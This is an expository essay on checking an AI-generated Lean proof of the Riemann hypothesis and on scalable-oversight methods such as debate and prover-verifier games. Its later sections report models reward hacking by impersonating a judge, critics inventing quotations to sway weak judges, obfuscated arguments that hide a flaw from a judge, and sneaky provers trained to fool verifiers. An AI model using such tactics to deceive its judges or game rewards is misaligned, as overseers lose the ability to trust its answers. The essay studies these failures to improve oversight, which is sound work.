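| Does the code prove that statement? | The code changes the meaning of a term, or assumes the conclusion. |
| Is the check itself sound? | A bug in the kernel lets a false proof through. |

Volunteers began testing the Riemann code within hours. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered yes to all four questions.

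### Does the formal statement match the theorem?

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a short piece of Lean code that looks like this theorem. It states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, although Lean accepts it as well-formed.

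People would notice this mistake as soon as they tried to prove the statement, because a false statement has no proof. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. If the code covered only exponents that are multiples of 4, the statement would be true, and Fermat himself knew how to prove it. The kernel would correctly accept a proof, but the theorem would not be the one people had asked about.

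A formal statement is a specification of what the proof is supposed to establish, and the kernel checks only the proof. A person has to read the specification to judge whether it expresses what mathematicians mean. The loan officer had the same problem when she reasoned correctly from a rule that her lender's model did not follow.

The Lean code published with a paper does not always state the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 results with code, and for about 38 of them, roughly one in eight, the code does not state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI presented the code as accompanying the papers and had not claimed that it covered every main theorem.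 Buzzard suspects that OpenAI published before some of the formal proofs were complete. A reader who saw that a paper came with checked code would be wrong to conclude from this alone that the kernel had checked its main theorem.

Even when the theorems match, the formal proof may differ from the written one. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion. They show that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written proof published with it, so passing Lean's check is no evidence that the written argument is correct. The Riemann release could not have this fault because it had no written proof.

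Some statements are also very hard to read. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met no one who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. This is good evidence against some mistakes, such as a definition that wrongly drops a group from the list, because the theorem would then be false and have no proof. It is weaker evidence against a definition that lets in too much, because the theorem would then be easier to prove.

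The Riemann hypothesis is a much better case, because its formal statement was already in Mathlib and takes only two lines. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll describe the project that put it there in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). In words, the statement is that for every complex number s, if

- ζ(s) = 0,
- s is not equal to −2(n+1) for any natural number n, and
- s is not 1,

then the real part of s is ½.

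The second condition excludes the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It uses n+1 because Lean's natural numbers start at zero, the same detail that spoiled the Fermat example. The third condition is there because the zeta function has no finite value at 1, but a function in Lean must return something for every input. A number theorist can check all this in a minute, but the check relies on Mathlib's definition of ζ being right. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted that definition before Alpöge's proof existed, and had no stake in making the hypothesis easier to prove. Maier also mentions that volunteers combined the proof with an existing formal argument to derive Robin's inequality, a statement about sums of divisors known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. This is further evidence that the hypothesis was stated correctly, because a badly garbled version would be unlikely to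 have the right consequences.

### Does the code compile, and does it prove that statement?

Compiling means running the code through Lean to see whether it reports any errors. Code on this scale needs an unusually powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the code until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had also put the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because a Lean file can contain instructions to do other things, such as delete files.

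Dozens of people compiled the Riemann code without errors and obtained identical copies of the raw proof, which Lean can export as plain data. Later checks used this export. Because plain data cannot run anything, malicious instructions in the source code could not have interfered with those checks.

Code that compiles might still prove something other than what its last line appears to state. An earlier file could give a familiar name a new meaning. It could also add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and that axiom could be the very result that needs proving. The code has 17 million lines, too many for anyone to rule this out by reading them.

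The communities addressed the problem by writing a separate file that contains only the statement of the hypothesis and relies only on Mathlib. Two independent tools then compared this statement and its underlying definitions with the theorem that Alpöge's code proves, and both found an exact match. To rule out hidden assumptions, Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology checked which axioms the theorem depends on. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists three, all standard in Lean, including the axiom of choice, which most mathematicians use freely. Sutherland also found that the copy of Mathlib used in the proof was identical, byte for byte, to the official one.

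To find out what this proof establishes, a person therefore has to read only two lines and the definitions they use, and can let the software check the 17 million lines.

### Is the check itself sound?

A proof checker is sound if it never accepts a proof of a false statement. A single failure would be serious, because any statement follows from a contradiction. If the checker accepted a proof of 0 = 1, someone could then prove both the Riemann hypothesis and its negation in a few lines.

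In 2026, people found a soundness bug of this kind in Lean's kernel. The discovery was part of a short spike in bugs found in the kernel, other Lean proof checkers and other proof assistants. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) attributes the spike to AI models, which had become very good at finding bugs. Some people also worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug because that was easier than finding a real proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, has never seen an agent try this without being asked.

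Much of the concern was about nested inductive types. An inductive type is one whose objects are built from simpler ones, as the natural numbers are built from zero by repeatedly adding one. It is nested if each object can contain a structure, such as a list, of other objects of the same type, like a folder that holds a list of folders. The kernel handles such a type by translating it into a group of simpler types and translating the results back. Breitner always found the theory behind this plausible, but the translation takes intricate bookkeeping, and he would expect mistakes there.

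One defence is to run the exported proof through several checkers that different people have written in different programming languages. A bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. On the first day, Sutherland ran the Riemann proof through nanoda, a checker written in Rust, which accepted it after 28 minutes. Another independent checker, lean4lean, accepted every file, although five needed a higher limit on the number of steps.

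The other defence is a checker that people have proved correct. Breitner first tried a program that would justify each of its steps. It interpreted every Lean expression as a set, and whenever it treated two expressions as equal, it had to prove that they stood for the same set. This would have guaranteed each proof it accepted, but it was too slow for practical use. His later checker, con-leche, comes with a general proof that it can never accept a false statement, so it doesn't need to justify each step. It checked nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems from the Riemann proof in just over three minutes. A second checker with a proof of this kind, con-ron, also accepted the Riemann proof.

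These guarantees hold relative to set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, and depend on the computer running the checker as written. Tymoczko's point therefore still holds to a small extent, because confidence in the result rests partly on experience with machines. But for the check to be wrong, several programs on several machines would all have to err in the same direction, and we also know only from experience that human referees are fallible. Very few theorems are as secure as this one by the standard of verifying.

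### Who understands the proof

Alpöge wrote in his note that he had steered the work towards a combination of two ideas and that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). According to Maier, he also wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

He did explain one central idea. The proof is based on Sergei Stepanov's method for counting the solutions of equations in finite number systems. The method constructs a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 12 has at most 12 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a triple zero at each solution, there can be at most four solutions. The ordinary whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero, so Claude suggested imitating the repeats with a long chain of theta lifts, which are operations that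 carry highly symmetrical functions from one setting to another. For a sum over the primes up to X, the length of the chain grows like the square root of X, so a sum up to ten thousand would need a chain of roughly a hundred lifts.

Alpöge partly passes the tests that philosophers have proposed for understanding a proof. He can name a key step and say why it was natural to try, but he could not give an overview of the whole proof. Maier wrote that, as of 22 November, nobody could explain it from end to end.

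Many reports attribute this to length, because Alpöge's note mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages. On 23 November he said the figure was a joke and apologised for it. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 gives the fullest account of his statement in *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (2026). He explained that he had not invented the number from nothing, but that such long-winded text was never suitable as a mathematical document, and he stressed that he was not withdrawing the proof. Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages, but VnExpress' *Trò đùa của nhà nghiên cứu Anthropic gây phẫn nộ* (2026) traces that number to an earlier joke of Alpöge's about a different project. There is no reliable page count, and neither figure measures how hard the proof is.

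Alpöge also admitted that the code was full of redundant material and that he should have tidied it up. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. They also produced a more readable edition of 300,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six kernels accepted the compact edition. Most of the original length was therefore not due to the difficulty of the theorems.

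Rubinstein has gone furthest in trying to explain the argument on paper. With the help of Claude and two other AI systems, he wrote a 265-page guide to the case of the zeta function. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from a single inequality about a weighted sum over prime powers, which gives readers something close to a plan of the proof. But the guide only reduces the inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright, and it relies on the Lean code for some of what it needs. Readers can learn from the guide why the inequality implies the Riemann hypothesis, but not yet why the inequality holds. Many mathematicians are interested in the proof, and hundreds came to hear Jack Thorne speak about it in Cambridge on 1 December, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

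AI proofs may also be hard to read because of their style, even when the mathematics is elementary. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three language models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* in order, using only what came before each one, and compared the proofs' citations with those in a standard English edition. About 40% of the models' citations were to basic material such as definitions and postulates, compared with 13% in the human proofs. The models tended to build an argument from the foundations where a human writer would cite a later, more powerful result.

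Part of this difference is only in how explicit the proofs are. In the main runs, about 68% of the models' proofs followed the same path as the human proof at a different level of detail, often citing postulates that the human text left unstated. The extra detail can still hide the important steps. About 27% of the models' proofs took a different route, and this happened more often when the propositions were harder.

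### Generating, verifying and digesting proofs

Terence Tao foresaw this situation in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. In the written version, *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) asks what mathematicians want when they set out to solve problems, and revises his answer in steps. If they only wanted as many solutions as possible, they would get many wrong ones, so someone has to verify the solutions. But nobody might understand a verified proof, so someone also has to explain it clearly. Other mathematicians then have to digest the result, which for Tao means absorbing it and using it in their own work. Finally, the result enters the textbooks, ideally with "its right proof rather than its first proof".

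These goals used to go together. A person who solved a hard problem usually understood the solution and could teach it to others, so by rewarding solutions, mathematicians also got understanding and explanation. Tao argues that AI separates these goals by making some stages much faster than others. Proofs then pile up, first waiting for someone to verify them and later for someone to explain them. In August he wrote that there might soon be a verified proof of a major result that no one understood well enough to explain, and three months later Alpöge released one.

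Tao thinks better writing by AI systems would not entirely solve the problem, because a proof can be too polished. Human authors leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and these show the reader where to slow down. If a text presents hard and easy steps equally smoothly, readers may enjoy it but learn very little.

On 20 November Tao ranked three AI-assisted results announced that day by how well digested they were, Torres reports. A readable proof about the Euler equations for fluids came first, and the Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean, came last. Using AI need not prevent mathematicians from understanding a proof. After Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster used AI and Lean on an earlier fluid problem, Buckmaster explained the main ideas to Tao by telephone in half an hour, according to Gamburd.

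### Is a derivation that nobody understands a proof?

Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think that a derivation nobody can follow lacks something a proof should have. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they describe proofs as intelligible and shareable, meaning that experts can grasp the ideas in them, discuss them and pass them on. Proofs can therefore justify belief without testimony. Mathematicians often take each other's word in practice, but any of them could in principle check an intelligible proof without trusting anyone. Formal derivations are very good at guaranteeing correctness, but De Toffoli and Duede want an ideal of proof that also requires insight, which they think the AI proofs have not provided.

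Teller's reply to Tymoczko applies here too. Whether people can follow a derivation affects what they learn from it, but it is less clear that it affects whether the derivation is a proof. If it did, an unchanged file could fail to be a proof in November and become one the next year because someone had written a good guide to it. De Toffoli and Duede could accept this, since whether a derivation is shareable depends on who is there to share it. They would then have to say what to call the file before the guide was written, given that it already establishes the theorem beyond reasonable doubt.

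Their argument about testimony is stronger. Anyone whose computer has about 50 gigabytes of memory can download the exported proof and run con-leche on it, so nobody has to take Alpöge's word, or Anthropic's. But a person who does this learns only that the program accepted the proof. She now trusts software instead of people, and although that trust is better grounded in this case, it still gives her no reason of her own for thinking that the zeros lie where they do.

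Others are glad to have the truth first and the explanation later, though they don't treat comprehension as unnecessary. Hales writes that what matters most to him is the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science. The Lean and Mathlib communities congratulated Alpöge and looked forward to work that would explain the new ideas. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson regards a Lean certificate as the strongest check there is, but Torres reports that he also expects that mathematicians will not be satisfied with it and that distilling the ideas will take years.

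How much is lost in the meantime depends on what people want the theorem for. The thousands of results that assume the Riemann hypothesis no longer depend on an unproved assumption, even if no one ever understands the proof. Securing those results takes only a correct statement and a sound check. A mathematician who hopes to adapt the method to another problem needs to know which steps matter and why they work, and she can't learn that from the kernel's verdict. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had this second purpose in mind when they signed an open letter in September 2026. Li and colleagues quote their claim that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

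Alpöge seems to agree about the purpose. According to 自由時報, he thinks that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis ought to be short, and that if it isn't, mathematicians may be missing the right definitions. He wants to write a proper proof, though he once took nearly ten years to write up some theorems from his student days. A file that compiles does not yet meet two of the requirements for the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize for the problem. The solution must have been in print for at least two years in a qualifying publication, and it must have won general acceptance among mathematicians.

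## Debate between AI systems before a weaker judge

Lean can check 17 million lines because every line is in a formal language. Most questions people ask AI systems can't be written that way. For example, no one can state in Lean that a research paper draws the right conclusion from its data. A person or another model has to judge the answer instead, and this judge may be much less capable than the system that produced it. Debate is a proposed way to get reliable verdicts from such a judge. Two AI systems argue over the answer, and the judge has to settle only a small part of the dispute.

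Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a training method in *AI safety via debate*. A round goes as follows:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each gives an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
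5. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training adjusts both debaters to win more often.

Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge likes warm weather and leans towards Bali, until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. A full comparison would cover many other considerations, such as beaches and prices, but the debate follows a single line of argument. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a novice who could not evaluate a single move can still see which of two strong players won.

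The method depends on their central claim about this game, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They write that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question. If it is, debaters trained to win should learn to be honest. The loan officer's false explanation survived because nobody thought of testing it on a debt-free high earner at an unlisted address. A debater rewarded for overturning the explanation would have had a reason to look for that case.

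### Counting primes with a judge who checks one number

Irving and colleagues use prime numbers to show how a dispute can narrow. In a small version, Alice and Bob debate how many primes there are up to 64. The right answer is 18, but Alice says 19. She must split the range in half and give a count for each half, with the two counts adding up to 19. Bob challenges one half, and Alice splits that half in the same way.

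| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 11 and 8 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 4 and 4 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 1 and 3 | 57–64 |
| 57–64 | 3 | 2 and 1 | 57–60 |
| 57–60 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 57–58 |
| 57–58 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 57 |

Alice now has to claim that 57 is prime. The judge finds that 57 is 3 × 19 and rules for Bob. Doubling the range adds only one more split, so a debate about the primes up to a trillion would need about forty splits.

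Suppose instead that Alice correctly says 18. All her smaller counts can then be correct too, so Bob loses wherever he takes the dispute. If he takes it to 57, Alice says that 57 is not prime, the judge confirms this, and the answer of 18 stands. The verdict is right, but the judge has checked only one of the 64 numbers and couldn't explain why the total is 18. The debate also wouldn't help the judge count the primes in another range.

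The check on 57 supports the answer only because of how the debaters reached 57. If Alice had said 19 and Bob had mistakenly challenged the range from 1 to 32, where her count was correct, the dispute would have ended at a true line and the judge would have ruled for Alice, reaching a false verdict without making a mistake. The verdict is reliable only if Bob wants to find the flaw and is able to.

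### The comparison with complexity theory

Irving and colleagues also asked how far a debate could in principle extend a judge's reach. They replaced the human judge with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time, which means that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Computer scientists use this as a rough definition of a feasible computation. The more the debaters contribute, the harder the questions that H can settle:

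| What H receives | H's verdict is right if the answer is yes exactly when | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | H accepts | P |
| One statement from Alice | some statement makes H accept | NP |
| A statement and Bob's reply | some statement makes H accept whatever Bob replies | Σ₂P |
| A long series of statements and replies | Alice has a winning strategy | PSPACE |

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes exact prime counting and perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns. The theorem is that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many statements gives the right answer. The proof is short because a known result describes PSPACE in terms of games with alternating moves.

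The theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly, which could take unlimited computing power, and that the judge follows the judging procedure without error. It doesn't show that training would produce such debaters or that a person could do the judging. Irving and colleagues call these arguments "analogies only". The arguments show that, in theory, a weak judge need not limit what debate can achieve.

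### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In 2020 Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater could exploit the limited computing power of real debaters, which is now called the obfuscated arguments problem. The dishonest debater splits a false claim into parts, one of which must be false, but neither side can work out which.

For example, we can know that a number is not prime without knowing its factors. If n is an odd prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, which shows that 91 is not prime without using its factors, 7 and 13. Similar tests are fast even for numbers with thousands of digits, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors of such numbers.

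Now suppose Alice claims that a huge product of two primes is itself prime. She divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor. Bob knows from a fast test that she is wrong. But to win, he has to name a range that contains a factor, and then ever smaller ranges inside it, which amounts to factoring the number. If only one of the ten parts is false at each of six levels, guessing will lead him to the flaw about one time in a million. Otherwise the judge sees a true statement and rules for Alice. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) notes that obfuscation also arose unplanned in Barnes's experiments.

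### Writing the whole argument out

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed protocols in which an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps to win, even against a dishonest debater who uses exponentially many. The protocols also cover AI systems that behave randomly, which the 2018 version could not handle well.

The drawback is that the debaters now have to write out the complete argument, in a form that a human could judge, rather than only the part in dispute. For a large change to a program, they would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The judge may still need to look at only one point, but the method covers only questions for which the debaters can write such an argument.

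### Estimating how likely each part is to be false

Prover-estimator debate, from the 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, still zooms in on one subclaim at a time but changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true and says how those probabilities are connected, rather than having to find the false one. Alice then chooses which subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She gains if his estimates in the next round, for the parts of that subclaim, support her answer. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

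Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that each has a 90% chance of being true but that exactly one is false, which implies that Alice's main claim is false. To gain much, Alice must pick the false subclaim, where Bob's 90% is badly wrong, but she can't tell which one it is. She will probably pick a true one, where Bob is off by only ten percentage points.

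Bob can use the same tactic against an honest Alice. If all ten subclaims are true, he can give each a probability of 90% and insist that one is false, and each estimate is only slightly wrong. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires the argument to be stable. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fixed number that measures how fragile the argument is. An argument that needs all ten subclaims has a ρ of 10, since ten 10% risks can add up to certain failure. If two-thirds of a set of studies support a drug, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

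The protocol needs stable arguments to be useful, because an honest Alice may lose if she can find only fragile arguments for a true claim. Safety doesn't depend on stability, because an honest Bob can beat false claims on average whether or not the arguments for them are stable. When the arguments are fragile, the protocol can't distinguish true claims from false ones, so it rejects both. Mathematical proofs are typically fragile, since one bad step can ruin them, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could use Lean for mathematical subclaims and debate the rest.

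The theorem also requires Alice to be able to answer every subclaim she puts forward, and Bob's work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so the verdict on a particular question can be wrong. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability, and three of its authors found and corrected the error.

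### Picking a subclaim at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problem. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob can either show that the argument is too fragile, in which case Alice loses, or pursue a random subclaim.

Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 published papers on a subject support a certain assumption, and lists 66 that do. If there is no majority, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the 66 don't belong on the list. A paper picked at random from the list will be one of these more than a quarter of the time. If Alice had listed only 50 papers, a single mistake could overturn her conclusion, and Bob would win by pointing this out.

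For other forms of argument, Bob gives each subclaim a weight. He makes the total weight as small as possible, while ensuring that every set of errors that would change the conclusion has a combined weight of at least 1. With 66 listed papers, it takes 17 errors to change the result, so each paper gets a weight of 1/17 and the total is about 3.9. This total measures fragility in the same way as ρ. If errors have changed the conclusion and Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, his chance of hitting a false one is at least 1/ρ.

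With a ρ of 4 and three levels of splitting, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim, and 300 debates would have a more than 99% chance. An honest Alice never loses, so one loss is enough to reject her claim. Checking everything would mean going through 99 × 99 × 99 items, or nearly a million.

Bob only has to know how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not which subclaim is false. The guarantee holds for every individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it can use human judgement only to get verdicts on questions.

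### Experiments up to 2024

The first experiment, in the 2018 paper, used images of handwritten digits. Two programs could see the whole image, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only the six pixels they revealed. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. Given six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. In the debates, the honest program won 88.9% of the time, even though its opponent could argue for whichever false digit worked best.

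Later experiments held debates in ordinary language, often on questions about a long passage that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarise them in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Short debates tested in 2022 did not make judges more accurate. In 2023, debates about a hidden passage worked better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In 2024, hidden-passage debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges. But when another 2024 study gave judges the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently work better than letting the judge answer alone.

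Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrank when judges could see the passage. Some of the early gains therefore seem to have come from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked. Quoting evidence is useful, but it differs from helping a judge evaluate a hard argument that the judge can already read in full.

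### Recent experiments with model judges

Elasky and colleagues tested this harder case with 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge who could see the whole problem decided whether the answer was correct. They scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and wrong ones.

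Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points over consultancy for three of the five pairs of models, and made no significant difference for the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two pairs, judges checked much less once a critic had joined in, and treated its disagreement as testimony. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from a single independent criticism.

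Debate is meant for training, however, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested it for that purpose in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes (reward hacking). By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or the critic, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

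With a critic, the judge's verdicts and the solutions both stayed about as accurate as before. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The lack of a later decline matters more than the small gain at the peak, because someone without the true answers would not know when to stop training.

The debates were often poor. The critic learned to point out steps the solution had skipped, but also to quibble over the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and easily swayed the judge, although a rebuttal from the first debater helped. In early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They also stress that mathematics has checkable answers,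 and that persuasive but false arguments may be much harder to detect in other subjects.

### Recent experiments with human judges

The largest recent test with people, published by Carro and colleagues in October 2026, had 507 participants. It covered ten little-known topics in science and technology, and about half the participants in each group started with a false belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing claims in three turns of up to 100 words each.

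The share of judges who picked the true claim rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Among those who talked to a single adviser instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement with debate is statistically significant, but the final accuracy is low. The percentages are consistent with 53 of 92 judges being right, and 92 people guessing at random would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

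Another group of judges read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a related one. For example, after a debate on American policy towards supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, a judge might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. This comes close to testing understanding, since the judges had to apply what they had read to a new case. They got 58.4% right, which was not significantly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit may carry over, because this score is close to the 57.6% in the main test. But the difference could plausibly be as large as 15 points in one direction or 13 in the other, so this is still uncertain.

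When the judges were models, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4b, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

None of these recent experiments tests the theorems directly, because the debaters argued freely and did not have to split a claim until one checkable line was left. The experiments therefore provide evidence on whether hearing an opponent helps a judge, but little evidence on how people would perform in the narrowing game.

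### What the judge has verified, and what the judge has to trust

In the narrowing game, the judge verifies one line and checks that each claim follows from its parts. The judge accepts the other lines unchecked because Bob would have attacked one of them if he could have won that way. The verdict on the whole answer therefore rests on trust, and the theorems state conditions under which that trust is warranted.

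A judge may be able to follow a debate to its conclusion without understanding the subject. In their 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, which comes down to whether a "free functor" is unique. Both debaters accept that it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. A judge who knows none of these terms can see that the conclusion follows. Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy, and asked whether people are good at checking statements containing words they do not understand. Some of the paper's wording, such as its description of two agents trained to "explain things to a human", suggests that a judge who has heard both sides will understand the answer, as people hope a jury does, but Irving and colleagues did not claim this.

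Later papers are more explicit that the judge need not fully understand the work being debated. In one example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2026 paper, a dispute about a large change to a program narrows to which version of a library the program uses. The judge can look that up without reading or fully understanding the change. The proposals therefore offer correct verdicts, but they don't promise that the judge will understand why the verdicts are correct.

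Whether a verdict is true of the world depends first on whether the judge has reliable facts to settle the dispute. The judge can look up a library version, and the debaters in the digit experiment could not lie about the pixels. But as Irving and colleagues observe, debating how a coin landed is pointless if nobody ever reveals the coin. The verdict also depends on how the debaters split the claim. If they agree that an assumption is justified when most published papers support it, a perfect debate will show what most papers support. If those papers share a mistake, the verdict will be correct under the rule but wrong about the world, much as a Lean proof can be valid even when the statement it proves was badly chosen.

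The judge's own mistakes are harder to deal with, because the theory mostly leaves them out. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, note that formal analyses of debate treat human judgements as defining what is correct. A belief that every judge shares would then count as true by definition. Even if the judge misread only one final line in a hundred, an honest Alice would lose at least one of those 300 debates about 95% of the time, so a rule that rejects a claim after one loss would reject nearly every claim.

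Zhang and colleagues allow for such slips in their own method, in which a person questions a single model. Suppose a false claim passes each check at most half the time, even counting slips, and the person handles 95% of checks on true claims correctly. With five checks, the risk of accepting a false claim falls to at most about 3%, but a true claim passes all five only 77% of the time. With ten checks, the risk falls to about 0.1%, but a true claim passes them all only 60% of the time.

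*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how developers might use debate to argue that a system is honest. As Elasky and colleagues summarise it, the argument needs rewards that developers can trust. It also assumes that training converges and explores enough, and that obfuscated arguments can be avoided.

A system trained through debate need not debate once training is over. Irving and colleagues write that it can stop after giving its answer, although it could also run a debate internally to improve that answer. A user who receives only the answer has no line of argument to check and hears no opposing case. She has only the system's testimony, and her grounds for believing it depend on what she knows about how well the training worked.

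## Training models to write solutions a weaker checker can follow

In a debate, an opponent looks for mistakes on the judge's behalf. Another approach is to train a model to write solutions in which a weaker reader can spot the mistakes alone. A model rewarded only for right answers may not learn to do this. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family this way on grade-school maths problems. It solved more of them, but its solutions grew longer, tackled each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging such solutions as they did with those of a less heavily trained model.

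Kirchner and colleagues call a solution legible if it is clear and easy to check. To keep solutions legible during training, they adapted a game that other researchers proposed in 2021.

### A helpful prover, a sneaky prover and a small verifier

The game has a prover, which writes solutions, and a verifier, which scores how likely each solution is to be correct. In the main experiment, training the verifier took about a thousandth of the computing power used to train the prover. The prover is instructed to play one of two roles, helpful or sneaky. Both should write solutions that the verifier accepts, but the helpful prover's solutions should be correct and the sneaky prover's incorrect.

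Each round of training has three steps:

1. The researchers train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using equal numbers of each.
2. They train the prover against this verifier.
3. They add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training examples, reset both models to their starting state and begin again.

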